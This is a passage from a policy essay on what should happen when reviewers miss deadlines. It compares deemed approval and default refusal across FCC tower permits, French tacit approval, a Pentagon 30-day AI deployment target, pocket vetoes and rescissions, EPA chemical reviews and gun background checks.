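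The FCC has since reopened that question. In *Build America* (2025), released that September, it asked whether a missed deadline should lead to an automatic grant, rather than leaving companies to rely solely on the courts, according to PolicyRisk's *FCC Proposes Faster Path for 5G Towers, Less Bureaucratic Snags*. Cities, counties and states quickly objected. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Agenda Targets November to Finalize Wireless Siting Rules* reports that the government's regulatory agenda projected final action for November 2026. In June 2026, the FCC also proposed rules for wired networks (FCC, 2026). They include a 120-day clock, and the period for reply comments ended on 5 November, according to JSI, a telecoms consultancy.

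When a city doesn't answer a permit application, the company now has to pay lawyers to sue and wait for a judge. With an automatic grant, the company could start building, and the city would have to sue to stop it. The FCC's legal case for imposing automatic grants is weaker than it was in 2013, because in 2024 the Supreme Court overruled the doctrine of deference to agencies that it had applied in *City of Arlington*. A judge might well doubt that Congress wanted the FCC to grant permits when cities don't answer, since Congress let companies sue in those cases.

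### France reverses its default

The European Union made tacit approval a general rule for businesses in its Services Directive of 2006. If an authority misses its deadline for answering an application to provide a service, the application counts as approved. A member state can choose a different rule if an overriding public interest, including the interests of third parties, justifies it. The authority may extend its deadline once, and must explain why before the original deadline expires.

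France went further with a law of 12 November 2013. Silence from a French authority had generally meant refusal for more than a century, but under this law two months of silence now means acceptance. The change took effect in 2014 for the state and in 2015 for local authorities.

Under the law, silence still means refusal for complaints, most requests for money, and disputes between an authority and its own staff. The same applies where automatic acceptance would endanger national security, public order or constitutional freedoms. The government can add exceptions by decree, and it issued about forty decrees in autumn 2014. By the government's count, the new rule covered about 1,200 procedures. A French applicant therefore has to look up the particular procedure to find out what silence means.

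French law also deals with the problem in Mahon's case. If an express approval would require public notice, the authority has to publish the request and the date on which it will be approved if the authority has not answered. If the approval is unlawful, the authority can withdraw it within four months.

EU law doesn't allow some decisions to be tacit. In a 2001 case against Belgium, the Court of Justice ruled that authorities could not grant permits by staying silent under several environmental directives, because the directives required them to examine each application. This reasoning applies well to AI. When a rule requires somebody to assess a system before an agency uses it, a missed deadline can't replace the assessment.

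### How offices avoid an automatic grant

An official who has run out of time can refuse, which lawyers sometimes call a *protective denial*. The overloaded board in the fraud case, which could read only 900 of its 5,000 requests, might send the same one-line refusal to the other 4,100. Default-allow would then have the same result as default-deny. An automatic grant therefore helps applicants less when the checker can easily refuse.

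Telecoms law makes refusal harder by requiring a local government to refuse in writing and support its decision with substantial evidence. In *T-Mobile South v. City of Roswell* (2015), the Supreme Court added that the government must give its reasons at essentially the same time as the refusal. If the fraud board had to do this, it would need to read all 4,100 requests before refusing them. This would stop it from refusing requests without looking, but an honest board with too few staff couldn't protect anybody from the requests it hadn't read.

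Officials can also find that an application is incomplete, which pauses or restarts the deadline. This is often fair, since a reviewer can't judge a mast without drawings. To stop local governments from asking for one document at a time, the FCC requires them to list everything missing within 30 days for larger equipment, or 10 days for small cells. Once the company responds, the local government can't raise new omissions. Some local governments insisted on a meeting before they would accept an application, so in 2018 the FCC ruled that time spent in a required preliminary step counts toward the deadline.

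An office can also ask the applicant to agree to more time. If the office says on day 55 that it will otherwise refuse the application, the applicant will usually agree, because an appeal or a new application would take longer. This makes it hard to tell a voluntary extension from a forced one.

England has useful figures on these agreements, although its ordinary planning law has no deemed approval. If a council doesn't decide in time, the applicant can appeal as if the council had refused. The government rates councils by how many decisions they make on time, but counts a decision as on time if the applicant agreed to wait. By that measure, councils decided nearly nine in ten major applications on time in 2023, but they decided only about a fifth within the statutory 13 weeks. Some of the applicants who agreed to wait may have been glad of the time to improve their plans. An official who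 saw only the first figure would have thought councils were usually meeting the statutory deadline.

Protective denials and tactical findings of incompleteness are harder to count, because a refusal written to beat the deadline may give the same reasons as one that follows a careful review. A sharp rise in refusals just before the deadline would suggest that some are protective, but officials also put off difficult applications, which may deserve refusal more often. Officials may also approve applications in a hurry and make more mistakes.

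### When the applicant is the government

The case for deemed approval assumes that the state is slow and that a citizen suffers for it. In the fraud case, the agency may have caused the delay itself by letting its review board shrink. The court in the Ojai case refused to let a city gain from its own failure, which supported automatic approval for a private developer. Applied to the agency in the fraud case, the same principle supports default-deny.

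The French exceptions support the same conclusion. The code that contains the two-month rule covers requests from the public, which it defines to exclude state bodies. Even if the definition included them, the request to pool the 40,000 people's records would probably fall under the exception for freedoms.

The safeguards that make deemed approval tolerable for a house also work less well for a secret investigation:

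| Safeguard | For a new house | For pooling 40,000 people's records |
|---|---|---|
| Complete application | The county can insist on drawings | The board can insist on a list of the data |
| Notice that silence will approve | Neighbours get a letter | A letter would warn the suspects |
| Appeal on the merits | A neighbour can go to court | People who don't know can't appeal |
| Reversal | A court can stop construction | The agency can delete the file, but investigators remember what they read |

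Only the first of these carries over easily. Telling an independent advocate with a security clearance, who could object on behalf of the people in the records, would partly substitute for notice. But the advocate would need enough time and staff to read the requests, or the advocate's office would be overloaded too.

Public bodies also use deemed approval with each other. Under a 2015 Italian reform, if one public body needs another's agreement to adopt a measure and gets no answer within 30 days, it can proceed as if the other had agreed. Bodies that protect health, the environment or cultural heritage have 90 days before their silence counts as agreement. In the United States, a federal agency planning a project that affects a state's coast has to tell the state how the project fits the state's coastal policies. If the state doesn't answer within 60 days, the agency may presume that it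 agrees.

These rules have a sensible purpose, since citizens also suffer if a flood barrier waits for years on a letter between two offices. Delays in approving some AI systems hurt people too. Suppose a benefits agency wants a system that can approve simple claims immediately but must pass all others to a human. Claimants lose money each week that the review board doesn't answer, so they are in much the same position as the bakery in Minnesota. The system may pay some people who don't qualify, but it can't take a benefit away from anybody. Default-allow could be reasonable for this system if the agency can switch it off quickly when it makes expensive mistakes.

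When a legislature decides whether silence should count as consent, it has to consider who would be hurt if nobody read the request, not just whether a government made it.

### Thirty days to deploy a model

A deadline can put pressure on a checker without changing the default, as in one proposal for military AI. In May 2026, a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee put forward text for the fiscal 2027 defence bill that would have the Pentagon's chief AI officer create a faster process for testing and authorising AI on platforms shared across many parts of the department. The objective is to make deployment possible "within 30 days after public availability".

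The text states no consequence for missing the 30-day objective. If security reviewers are still working on day 31, nothing in it authorises the model, so the default is still refusal. The process would also have to comply with existing rules on testing. Congress would get a report on progress towards the objective in each fiscal year from 2027 to 2030.

Like section 1513, the proposal is part of the defence bill and not yet law. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists the rapid deployment framework as section 1523 of the House bill. The Senate's version has more AI provisions, including requirements for responsible development and human oversight.

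The Pentagon already has the same target without the bill. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains that Hegseth, in his "speed wins" memo of January 2026, told the chief AI officer to arrange for vendors' latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. The officer must also measure the speed of deployment on the department's priority projects and report it every month. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) notes that the 30-day capability is a "primary procurement criterion" in the memo. A vendor that can't meet it may lose future business, even though the reviewers face no stated penalty.

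Reviewers will still feel the pressure if their superiors judge them by speed. A reviewer who finds a serious flaw and spends 45 days getting the vendor to fix it misses the target, but would have met it by approving the model on day 29. As in England, the department could also meet the target on paper, for example by giving a model to twenty users on day 30 and calling it deployed.

The Pentagon's 30 days begin when a company releases its model to the public, whereas Minnesota's deadline begins when the bakery has sent everything the agency needs. If the company hands over its security documents on day 20, the reviewers have ten days left. The procurement criterion gives vendors a reason to send documents early, perhaps even before release, but counting from the day the documents are complete would still be fairer to the reviewers. The department could report the vendor's delay separately.

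The military has good reason to hurry, since a model that arrives a year late may be several generations behind what an opponent can buy. Congress could speed up approval by adding a sentence that authorises any model the reviewers haven't rejected in 30 days. But this would put untested software on platforms used across the department, and nobody involved would have much reason to object. The vendor wants the sale and the office that asked for the model wants to use it, while the people a faulty model might harm get no notice and have no appeal.

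A milder consequence would be to pass an overdue review to a named senior official, who would have to approve the model, refuse it or set a new date with reasons. Congress could also ask that its annual report include not just the number of days but how many models the Pentagon's reviewers had rejected or restricted, and why. Members could then see whether reviews were getting faster because the process had improved or because the reviewers had stopped objecting.

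## Who controls the clock in pocket vetoes and pocket rescissions

The Pentagon's 30-day target for new models starts on a date that the vendor chooses. Control over such dates can matter more than the default rule, because a party that can move the start or end of a review window can sometimes change whether silence counts as approval or refusal. American presidents and Congresses have fought over this control for a century, first over unsigned bills and more recently over unspent money.

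### One clause with two defaults

After both houses pass a bill, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it or return it with objections. If the president does neither, the bill becomes law, unless Congress "by their Adjournment prevent its Return", in which case the bill dies. Killing a bill this way is called a *pocket veto*.

If Congress sends the president a bill on Tuesday 1 December 2026, the count starts on Wednesday, skips Sunday 6 December and ends at midnight on Saturday 12 December.

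| What the president does by 12 December | Congress is still in session | Congress adjourned for good on 10 December |
|---|---|---|
| Signs the bill | It becomes law | It becomes law |
| Objects to the bill | It goes back, and two-thirds of both houses can override | No house is sitting to take it back, so it dies |
| Nothing | It becomes law | It dies |

Without the ten-day limit, a president could kill any bill by ignoring it. The exception keeps Congress from making a bill law by passing it on its last day and going home before the president has time to object. But it also gives the president more power than an ordinary veto does, because Congress can't override a pocket veto and the bill's supporters have to start again with a new one.

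Congress largely controls which default applies. It decides when to adjourn, and the president's ten days to act don't begin until it presents the bill. Leaders who fear a pocket veto can hold the bill until after a break or keep Congress formally in session. But the Constitution doesn't define what kind of adjournment prevents the president from returning a bill, and presidents have claimed pocket vetoes during breaks of only a few days.

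### Who can take delivery of a veto

In June 1926 Congress sent President Coolidge a bill that would have let several Native American tribes in Washington State sue the federal government. Congress ended its session on 3 July, and the president's ten days to sign or return the bill ran out on 6 July without a signature. The tribes argued that the bill was now law, because the same Congress would meet again in December and only its final adjournment could prevent the bill's return. In the *Pocket Veto Case* (1929), the Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the president could return a bill only to a house that was in session. He couldn't leave it with a clerk instead, partly because the bill could then spend months in "suspended animation" while the public didn't know whether it was law.

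The Court softened this in *Wright v. United States* (1938). President Roosevelt had vetoed a bill that would have let David Wright reargue a claim against the government. The Senate was in a three-day recess, so the veto message went to its secretary. Wright argued that this wasn't a valid return and that the bill had therefore become law. The Court disagreed, holding that Congress hadn't adjourned, since the House was still sitting, and that an officer of the Senate could accept a veto during such a short recess.

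An officer who can accept a veto also makes it harder for a president to claim that nobody was there to receive it. On 14 December 1970, President Nixon received a bill to pay for the training of family doctors. It had passed with one vote against it in the Senate and two in the House, so Congress would probably have overridden an ordinary veto. Both houses left for Christmas on 22 December, and the Senate authorised its secretary to receive messages while it was away. Nixon's ten days to act ended on Christmas Day, and he declared a pocket veto. Senator Edward Kennedy sued. In *Kennedy v. Sampson* (1974), a federal appeals court ruled that the short break hadn't prevented Nixon from returning the bill, so it had been law since 25 December 1970.

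The Senate had in effect changed the default by authorising one official to accept messages on its behalf. Both houses now make such arrangements routinely. The law on breaks between annual sessions is less certain. An appeals court rejected a pocket veto that President Reagan claimed during such a break, but the Supreme Court threw out that decision in 1987 because the dispute no longer had any practical effect.

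Some presidents have responded to the uncertainty with a *protective return*. They declare that the bill has died by pocket veto but send it back to Congress in case a court disagrees. George W. Bush did this with the annual defence policy bill in December 2007, and Barack Obama did it in 2010 with a bill about notarised documents. The House treated both as ordinary vetoes, and its vote to override Obama failed. If both houses had voted to override, Congress would have regarded the bill as law while the president regarded it as dead.

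### Forty-five days to cancel spending

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 has a clock with the opposite weakness. Congress passed it after President Nixon refused to spend large sums that Congress had appropriated. A president who wants to cancel money must now ask Congress for a *rescission*. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) explains that the president has generally been able to withhold the money while Congress considers the request, for up to 45 days of "continuous session". Senators can't filibuster a rescission bill, so it needs only a simple majority. If Congress doesn't pass the bill in time, the president has to release the money and can't propose cancelling it again.

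The rescission procedure gives the president temporary permission to stop spending at once, but the spending must resume if Congress does not act. The procedure worked as designed in 2025, when President Trump asked in May to cancel $9.4 billion and Congress cancelled $9 billion of it in July. No president had won a rescission bill this way since 1992.

Recesses can stretch the 45 days, because the count skips any day when either house is on a break of more than three days with a fixed return date. On 25 July 1975, President Ford asked to cancel $10 million for community services. Without a break, the window would have closed on 8 September, leaving three weeks to spend the money. But Congress was away for nearly all of August, and the money expired on 30 September with almost a month of the window left. In 1977, a long summer recess had the same effect on $21 million that President Carter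 wanted to cancel. Congress didn't agree to Carter's request until November.

Both houses now usually hold *pro forma* sessions during their breaks, in which a few members meet for minutes and do no business. Because of these sessions, the days of a break still count, and a summer recess alone no longer lengthens the window. A president who wants the money to expire before the window closes has to send the request later.

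### Asking when no answer can come in time

On 28 August 2025, Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The money would expire in 33 days, at the end of September, but the 45-day window would run until 12 October. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump attempts pocket rescission to cut $4.9 billion in foreign aid* (2025), the request included $3.2 billion for international development, $900 million in contributions to the United Nations, and money for peacekeeping. The White House openly called it a "pocket rescission".

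A pocket rescission works only on money with an expiry date. After that date, an agency can use the money to settle old commitments but can't make new ones. The tactic doesn't work where a law requires the government to pay, as with grants divided among the states by formula, because the Impoundment Control Act gives the president no power to withhold that money.

| Request | End of the 45 days | Money expires | Days from request to expiry |
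|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 1975 | Late October, because of the recess | 30 September | 67 |
| 28 August 2025 | 12 October | 30 September | 33 |
| 25 September 2026 | 9 November, if every day counts | 30 September | 5 |

Wallach (2025), in *Pocket Rescissions*, observes that this timing seems to flip the default. If Congress does nothing, the president loses an ordinary request but wins a late one. A late request may even go beyond default-allow, under which a refusal still counts. *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, an analysis by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the practice, notes the administration's claim that it could keep withholding the money even if Congress voted the request down. Congress would instead have to pass a new law within weeks, and the president could veto it. The president would then need the support of 34 senators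 to succeed, whereas an ordinary rescission needs a majority in both houses.

Aid groups were already in court over the frozen money. The second part of the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) describes how an appeals court partly lifted an order against the government on 28 August and how Trump sent the request within hours. On 3 September a district judge ordered the government to commit the money before it expired. Chief Justice John Roberts suspended that part of the order on 9 September, and the full Supreme Court extended the suspension on 26 September, four days before the money was due to expire.

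Public Citizen's *The Supreme Court's Decision in AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition*, a critical summary by an advocacy group, explains that the Court's majority thought the government had made a sufficient case that the Impoundment Control Act barred the groups' lawsuit. The majority also gave more weight to the harm to the president's foreign policy than to the harm to the groups. Three justices dissented. The brief order didn't decide whether a president may withhold money until it expires, and the majority wrote that it wasn't a final ruling on the merits. But the aid groups needed a ruling on that question by 30 September, and they lost about $4 billion because they didn't get it in time.

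### The second attempt

A proposal to ban pocket rescissions failed in the Senate in January 2026, according to *Recent Developments on Impoundments, Apportionments, Grants*, fedbudgetguy's running log of budget disputes. In June, Trump's nominee for deputy director of OMB told senators he couldn't promise that the administration wouldn't use the tactic again (Scholtes, 2026, *OMB nominee 'can't commit' to forgoing 'pocket rescissions'*).

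The administration used a pocket rescission again on Friday 25 September 2026. Freking (2026), in *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*, reports that the request covered 11 accounts and that most of the money was for services to refugees and unaccompanied migrant children. The House had already left until after the November elections. CREW's *Three things you need to know about Trump's "pocket rescission" proposal* (2026) notes that the White House announced it was "utilizing a pocket rescission", so it was not really waiting for Congress to answer.

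GAO told congressional leaders on 29 September that letting the $810 million expire would be illegal. Roll Call's *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) reports that budget director Russell Vought dismissed the opinion and called GAO "hyper partisan".

This time the money was for domestic programmes, so the government may find it harder to argue from foreign policy as it did in 2025. It also told the Supreme Court that year that the act set up a dialogue between the branches, which private lawsuits would disrupt. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities sees a weakness in that argument too, because a request sent five days before the deadline, with one house away, is hard to describe as a dialogue.

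Several states and a group of education grantees sued, according to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump's funding clawback* (2026). The fastest case concerned a housing counselling programme. The *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed by the National Urban League and nine other nonprofits, states that the request covered $56.1 million of the $57.5 million that Congress had provided for the programme.

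Late on 30 September, Judge Jia Cobb suspended the expiry date for that money. *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds* (Hood-Nuño, 2026) reports that she wasn't ready to grant or deny the groups' broader request. She was equally reluctant to let the money expire before she ruled. According to Miller's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump's efforts to cut $56M in housing funding*, the government objected that a court couldn't override deadlines set by Congress. That objection has some force, since Congress does set the dates. But if the date had stood, the government would have won because the judge needed more time.

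GAO can also sue under the act, and the 2025 order suggests that GAO may be the only body that can enforce it. But GAO normally has to wait 25 days before suing, which is too long when the money expires in five. It also has only an acting head. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, told reporters that the acting head was "understandably" wary of suing without direct approval from Congress, according to a Politico report that fedbudgetguy quotes.

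### Two readings of one sentence

Under section 1012(b) of the act, money that a president proposes to cancel "shall be made available for obligation unless" Congress completes a rescission bill within the 45 days. Obligating money means making a binding commitment to pay it, for example by signing a grant agreement.

GAO reads this as an order to release the money unless Congress agrees to cancel it. Because expired money can't be made available, GAO concludes that the president has to release the funds early enough for officials to commit them with proper care before they expire, even if the 45 days haven't ended. GAO also relies on the act's history, because Congress wrote it to stop presidents from cancelling spending alone, and on a clause that preserves other laws requiring the government to spend.

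GAO's *What is a "Pocket Rescission" and is It Legal?* (2025) also argues on constitutional grounds that a president who lets money lapse this way in effect changes the law by shortening the time Congress gave agencies to use it. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down an act that let presidents cancel individual spending items after signing them into law. If a statute can't give presidents that power even expressly, GAO sees no reason to read the same power into a statute that doesn't mention it.

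OMB notes that section 1012 sets no last date for a rescission request and doesn't require the president to release money before the 45 days are over. The next section, which covers *deferrals* (postponed spending), forbids any delay past the end of the fiscal year, so OMB reasons that Congress knew how to set such a limit but didn't set one for rescissions. OMB also points out that money lapsed in this way under Ford and Carter. In 1975 GAO itself urged Congress to amend the act to prevent this, and a 2019 bill would have done so, but Congress never made the change. The administration answers the constitutional argument by saying that the president repeals nothing, because the money expires on the date that Congress chose.

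Legislative Procedure's blog post *Pocket Rescissions Are Not Illegal* adds the practical argument that if the president had to keep spending while Congress considered a rescission request, there might be nothing left to cancel. It also points out that Congress could have given the money a later expiry date or exempted it from the rescission process.

The district judge in the foreign aid case went further than GAO and appeared to conclude that the president can't withhold anything until Congress votes. That reading would settle the timing problem, but it conflicts with how presidents of both parties have used the act.

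OMB's comparison with the deferral section is a good textual argument, and GAO concedes that its position "has evolved over time". The precedents are less persuasive, because Ford and Carter both sent their requests in July, early enough for the 45 days to end before October if Congress had stayed in session. In 2025 and 2026 the president chose dates that were too late for that. The practical argument also falls well short of supporting OMB's position, since a president can protect the money by asking in the spring, when GAO accepts that the president may withhold it.

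OMB's reading would also let a president always escape the duty to release expiring money by asking late enough. Congress probably didn't intend that in a law against impoundment. Wallach, who thinks both sides have a case, calls the tactic an unfortunate loophole that Congress should have closed. As of October 2026, no court had ruled for the administration on the merits.

### When the checker loses its veto

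The 1974 act's deferral section originally let a president postpone spending unless either house voted against the delay. Deferrals were allowed by default, but stopping one took only a simple majority in one house and no presidential signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held such one-house vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha*, removing that check.

The Reagan administration argued that the president could still defer spending even though Congress had lost its legislative veto. If it was right, Congress could stop a deferral only by passing a law, which the president could veto. In 1986 the administration deferred money for housing and community development, and several cities and members of Congress sued. In *City of New Haven v. United States* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled that the power to defer was invalid without the legislative veto. The judges concluded that the Congress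 of 1974, angry about Nixon's impoundments, wouldn't have given presidents this power if it had known that it couldn't keep the legislative veto. Later in 1987, Congress limited deferrals to a few purposes, such as saving money through greater efficiency.

For national emergencies and arms sales, presidents kept the power and Congress kept only a much weaker check. A statute can prevent this outcome by ending the permission if a court strikes down the right to object. The Coons–Reed bill could use such a clause for its 30-day committee objection. Otherwise, the exemption for certain autonomous weapons might survive with nobody able to object.

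The limits on deferrals also matter for pocket rescissions, because a president can cancel money at the end of September only if agencies haven't committed it by then. Wallach calls the tactic "a kind of legal sleight of hand" because the request itself looks lawful but depends on earlier delays that the act forbids. House Budget Committee Democrats (2025), who opposed the foreign aid request, noted that $3.2 billion of $3.9 billion in development money was still uncommitted in late August. Some of that delay may have been routine, since agencies often commit money late in the year. But a court that looks only at the final request will miss any earlier unlawful delay.

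### Closing the gaps in the fraud case

The fraud agency could use the same tactics on its review board. Suppose the board closes for the holidays at 17:00 on Thursday 24 December and reopens at 09:00 on Monday 4 January. The agency sends its request to pool the 40,000 people's records just as the board is leaving. What happens depends partly on whether the 72 hours run through the holiday:

| Rule | The 72 hours run through the holiday | The 72 hours start when the board is back |
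|---|---|---|
| Default-allow | Pooling starts on 27 December | Pooling starts on 7 January if the board doesn't answer |
| Default-deny | The request fails on 27 December | The request fails on 7 January if the board doesn't answer |
| Temporary permission | The agency has the pooled data for three days | The agency has the pooled data for nearly two weeks |

Excluding holidays from the deadline count (a form of tolling) protects the board under default-allow, but under temporary permission it gives the agency more time with the data, much as the long recess of 1975 gave Ford more time. Under default-allow, hours should count only while enough members are available to decide. Under temporary permission, every hour should count, and the agency shouldn't be able to start while the board is closed unless a member on call agrees.

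The board's response window can also outlast the opportunity at stake. Suppose claimants must collect a one-off heating grant by 31 January. On 30 January the agency uses a temporary permission to freeze the grants of 300 people it has flagged. Three days later the board still hasn't answered, so the freeze has to end, but the grants have already lapsed. This is a small pocket rescission. The rule should extend the claimants' deadline by the length of the freeze plus a few days to collect the money, so that a temporary hold can't become permanent.

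Default-deny can go wrong in the same way. If a phone company will delete location records in two days, a board with 72 hours to answer can defeat the agency's request just by waiting. A better rule would let the agency order the company to keep a copy that nobody may read until the board decides. The records would then still be available if the board approved the request on the third day.

For federal money, Wallach suggests ending the withholding after 45 days or when the funds expire, whichever comes first, or perhaps moving the second deadline to 15 days before expiry. Ending it on the expiry date would be too late, because officials can't responsibly award hundreds of grants in an afternoon. Even 15 days might be too short for a complicated programme. A bill by Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, would make OMB release funds at least 90 days before they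 expire, though an agency might still be slow to award them. Congress could also stop money from expiring while a request to cancel it is pending, or for some time afterwards. This would be the most reliable fix, because a president would gain nothing by asking late.

The agency and the board may also disagree about when the request arrived. If the agency's log records it at 16:58 on Friday and the board's system records it at 09:10 on Monday, their deadlines are more than 64 hours apart. Under default-allow, the agency could start pooling on Monday afternoon while the board thought it had until Thursday. A register that neither side runs should timestamp each complete request, and the 72 hours should run from that time. The board should also name an officer who can receive requests when its members are away, as the Senate does with its secretary. If the two sides still disagree, the records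 should stay separate until an outside official has ruled on the date.

Good timestamps won't stop an agency from holding a request until the last moment. Officials should therefore have to state on the form when they first knew they would need permission. If they have known for a month, they shouldn't get a faster procedure or a temporary permission just because little time is left. A real emergency is an exception, and the agency should be able to show that it asked as soon as it could.

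Somebody also has to be able to enforce the dates while they still matter. An inspector general who had to wait 25 days before challenging the pooling would be no more useful than GAO was in September 2026. For a 72-hour window, the inspector should be able to stop the pooling the same day and argue about it afterwards.

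## What has been measured when reviewers run out of time

An inspector who can stop the pooling the same day helps little if the board has too many requests to read. Two large American programmes show what happens to requests that reviewers don't finish in time. In 2016, Congress changed the default for new chemicals from allow to deny. The default for gun sales is still allow, but the FBI keeps checking some buyers after the sale and so learns which sales it should have stopped. Research on drug approvals gives evidence of how well reviewers decide when a deadline is close.

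### New chemicals before and after 2016

A company that wants to make a new chemical in the United States must first send a premanufacture notice to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the company could start production 90 days later unless the EPA had found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) explains that since the act was amended in June 2016, the company has had to wait for the EPA's finding on the chemical's risk.

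Under the old rule, EPA often approved a chemical by deliberately not acting on it. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency made formal findings on about 20% of submissions and "dropped" the other 80% from further review, which let those chemicals go to market. Staff had presumably looked at the dropped submissions long enough to decide that they needed no more work. The amendment therefore protected the public from notices nobody had read, but it also took away the agency's easiest way of approving a chemical.

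| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Premanufacture notices a year | 568 to 659 (fiscal 2010–2015) | 167 to 416 (fiscal 2017–2024) |
| Share needing a formal finding | None (about 20% got one) | All |
| Reviews finished within 90 days | No exact counterpart, since most notices needed no decision | 0% to 14% a year (2017 to May 2022) |
| Submissions under review | 334 (around the time of the change) | 571 (June 2026) |

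GAO also reports that 66% of reviews were on time in the second half of 2016, but that period was so short that mostly quick reviews could finish within it. In every later period, more than half of the completed reviews took over 180 days.

EPA disputes that it missed these deadlines. Its rules let a company voluntarily suspend the 90 days, and the agency told GAO that it had obtained suspensions in almost all cases. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* also reports that applicants often agree to a longer review. As with English planning agreements, it's hard to know how voluntary this is, because a company that insists on its deadline still can't start production without a finding.

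A backlog formed almost at once. A law firm's alert, *EPA Confirms It Will Regulate Most New Chemicals*, reports that EPA applied the new requirement to the 334 submissions it already had and restarted their reviews. By January 2017, about 600 were waiting. The agency later cut the backlog to about 150, but it grew again. On 1 April 2025, EPA had 427 notices and 137 exemption applications under review. For 136 of the 427 notices, it was waiting for the company to send information or sign an order, so the total overstates the reviewers' workload.

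### What the new default did and didn't cause

The amendment came with other changes that make the figures harder to interpret. By a rough comparison, the number of findings EPA had to make each year rose by about half. Before the change, EPA received roughly 617 premanufacture notices a year and made findings on a fifth of them, or about 123. In fiscal 2024 it received 192 notices of all types. EPA describes its workload as having grown about fivefold because it now makes findings on all notices, but that figure does not account for companies sending far fewer of them.

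The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), a page by the industry's trade association, links the fall in submissions to the amended law and uncertainty about review times, and puts the steepest decline in fiscal 2017. But EPA's table shows premanufacture notices falling from 416 in fiscal 2017 to 371 in 2018, then to 178 in 2019, the year EPA raised the standard fee for a notice from $2,500 to $16,000. The fee more likely explains such a sudden drop, though some companies probably did give up on new chemicals because of the wait.

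Restrictions increased too. In fiscal 2013 to 2015, EPA received 1,883 premanufacture notices and issued 98 consent orders, which set conditions on making or using a chemical. That is a rate of about 5% (EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*). From fiscal 2017 to 2024, 55% of its findings allowed production only with restrictions. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because EPA also used to restrict chemicals through separate rules on new uses, and companies withdrew many notices when they expected trouble. Still, the increase is too large to be an artefact of the categories.

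Reversing the default explains only part of the change in outcomes. The share of findings that allowed a chemical without restrictions was 22% in fiscal 2018, 77% in 2019 and 19% in 2023, though silence meant refusal in all three years. Officials had changed how they applied the legal standard. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, Richard Engler, testifying for a chemical industry coalition, argued that the vagueness of two phrases in the amended law, "may present unreasonable risk" and "reasonably foreseen" circumstances, had led EPA to restrict even biodegradable substances that it lists elsewhere as safer ingredients (Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026)).

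Staff shortages made the delays worse. Congress kept the programme's budget roughly level for six years after giving it more work. In fiscal 2022 the chemicals office had the equivalent of 305 full-time staff and estimated that it needed 374. In June 2022, the division for new chemicals had two human health assessors. EPA considers lack of money the main cause of the delays, while GAO also criticises the agency for planning its hiring poorly. The shortage has probably worsened. Michal Freedhoff, a former head of the office, told the same Senate hearing that about a quarter of EPA's staff had left in the previous year.

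Default-deny worked tolerably under the same law when requests were few and easy, which is the best evidence that it doesn't have to cause a backlog. Companies also need a finding from EPA before they can sell new genetically modified microbes, and EPA has 90 days to make it. From 2017 to 2021, EPA finished between 73% and 97% of these reviews on time each year. There were never more than 40 in a year, and EPA allowed all but one of the 159 microbes it reviewed between June 2016 and May 2022 without restrictions.

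EPA can also speed up without changing the default. EPA (2025) announced in August that, after changing its procedures, it had finished risk assessments for 106 low-volume exemptions in two months. But full reviews remain slow. In May 2026 the American Chemistry Council counted 453 pending notices, of which 416 were past 90 days and 307 had waited more than a year. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) put the whole backlog at 571 on 1 June, down from 584 in January.

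A backlog like this creates pressure to restore the old default. At the March hearing, Senator Alex Padilla worried that a draft bill would allow new chemicals when "a critically understaffed EPA" couldn't finish reviewing them in time, and Freedhoff compared this to the 1976 law. Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that supports reform and employs Engler, replied that it saw no such route in the draft, except in one special "stewardship" pathway. Congress then put the question off with a stopgap law, signed in September, that extended the agency's power to charge fees only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*).

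These figures don't measure whether people are healthier. Nobody knows how many of the dropped chemicals harmed someone, or how many harms the later restrictions prevented. Industry representatives told GAO that new chemicals are usually safer than those they replace, so a delay can expose people to more risk. But companies started making only about 35% of the chemicals they gave notice of before 2016. Many of the approvals EPA now delays would therefore have led to no product, so the average loss from a blocked notice is smaller than the backlog implies.

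### Gun sales that go ahead without an answer

Before selling a gun, a licensed American dealer asks the FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System whether the buyer may legally own one. About nine in ten checks get an answer within minutes. If the FBI hasn't answered after three business days, the dealer may usually go ahead with the sale, which officials call a "default proceed". The dealer can also refuse. Walmart sells only to buyers who have passed the check, according to *Background Check Procedures*, a guide from Giffords, which campaigns for stricter gun laws.

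In 2018 the FBI missed the three-day deadline on about 276,000 gun background checks, or 3.35% of the total, according to ThinkProgress' *As Congress considers a fix to gun loophole* (2019). In 2017 the share was 3.59%. Giffords, citing the FBI's report for 2025, reports 258,608 late checks that year, about 4%.

The FBI keeps investigating for up to about 90 days. If it finds that a buyer whose check ran late was prohibited and may have the gun, it refers the case to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), whose agents try to recover it. In 2017 the FBI confirmed 4,864 sales to prohibited buyers and couldn't establish whether a sale had happened in another 1,140 cases. Referrals later fell, with Giffords counting at least 4,112 in 2022 and 2,232 in 2025.

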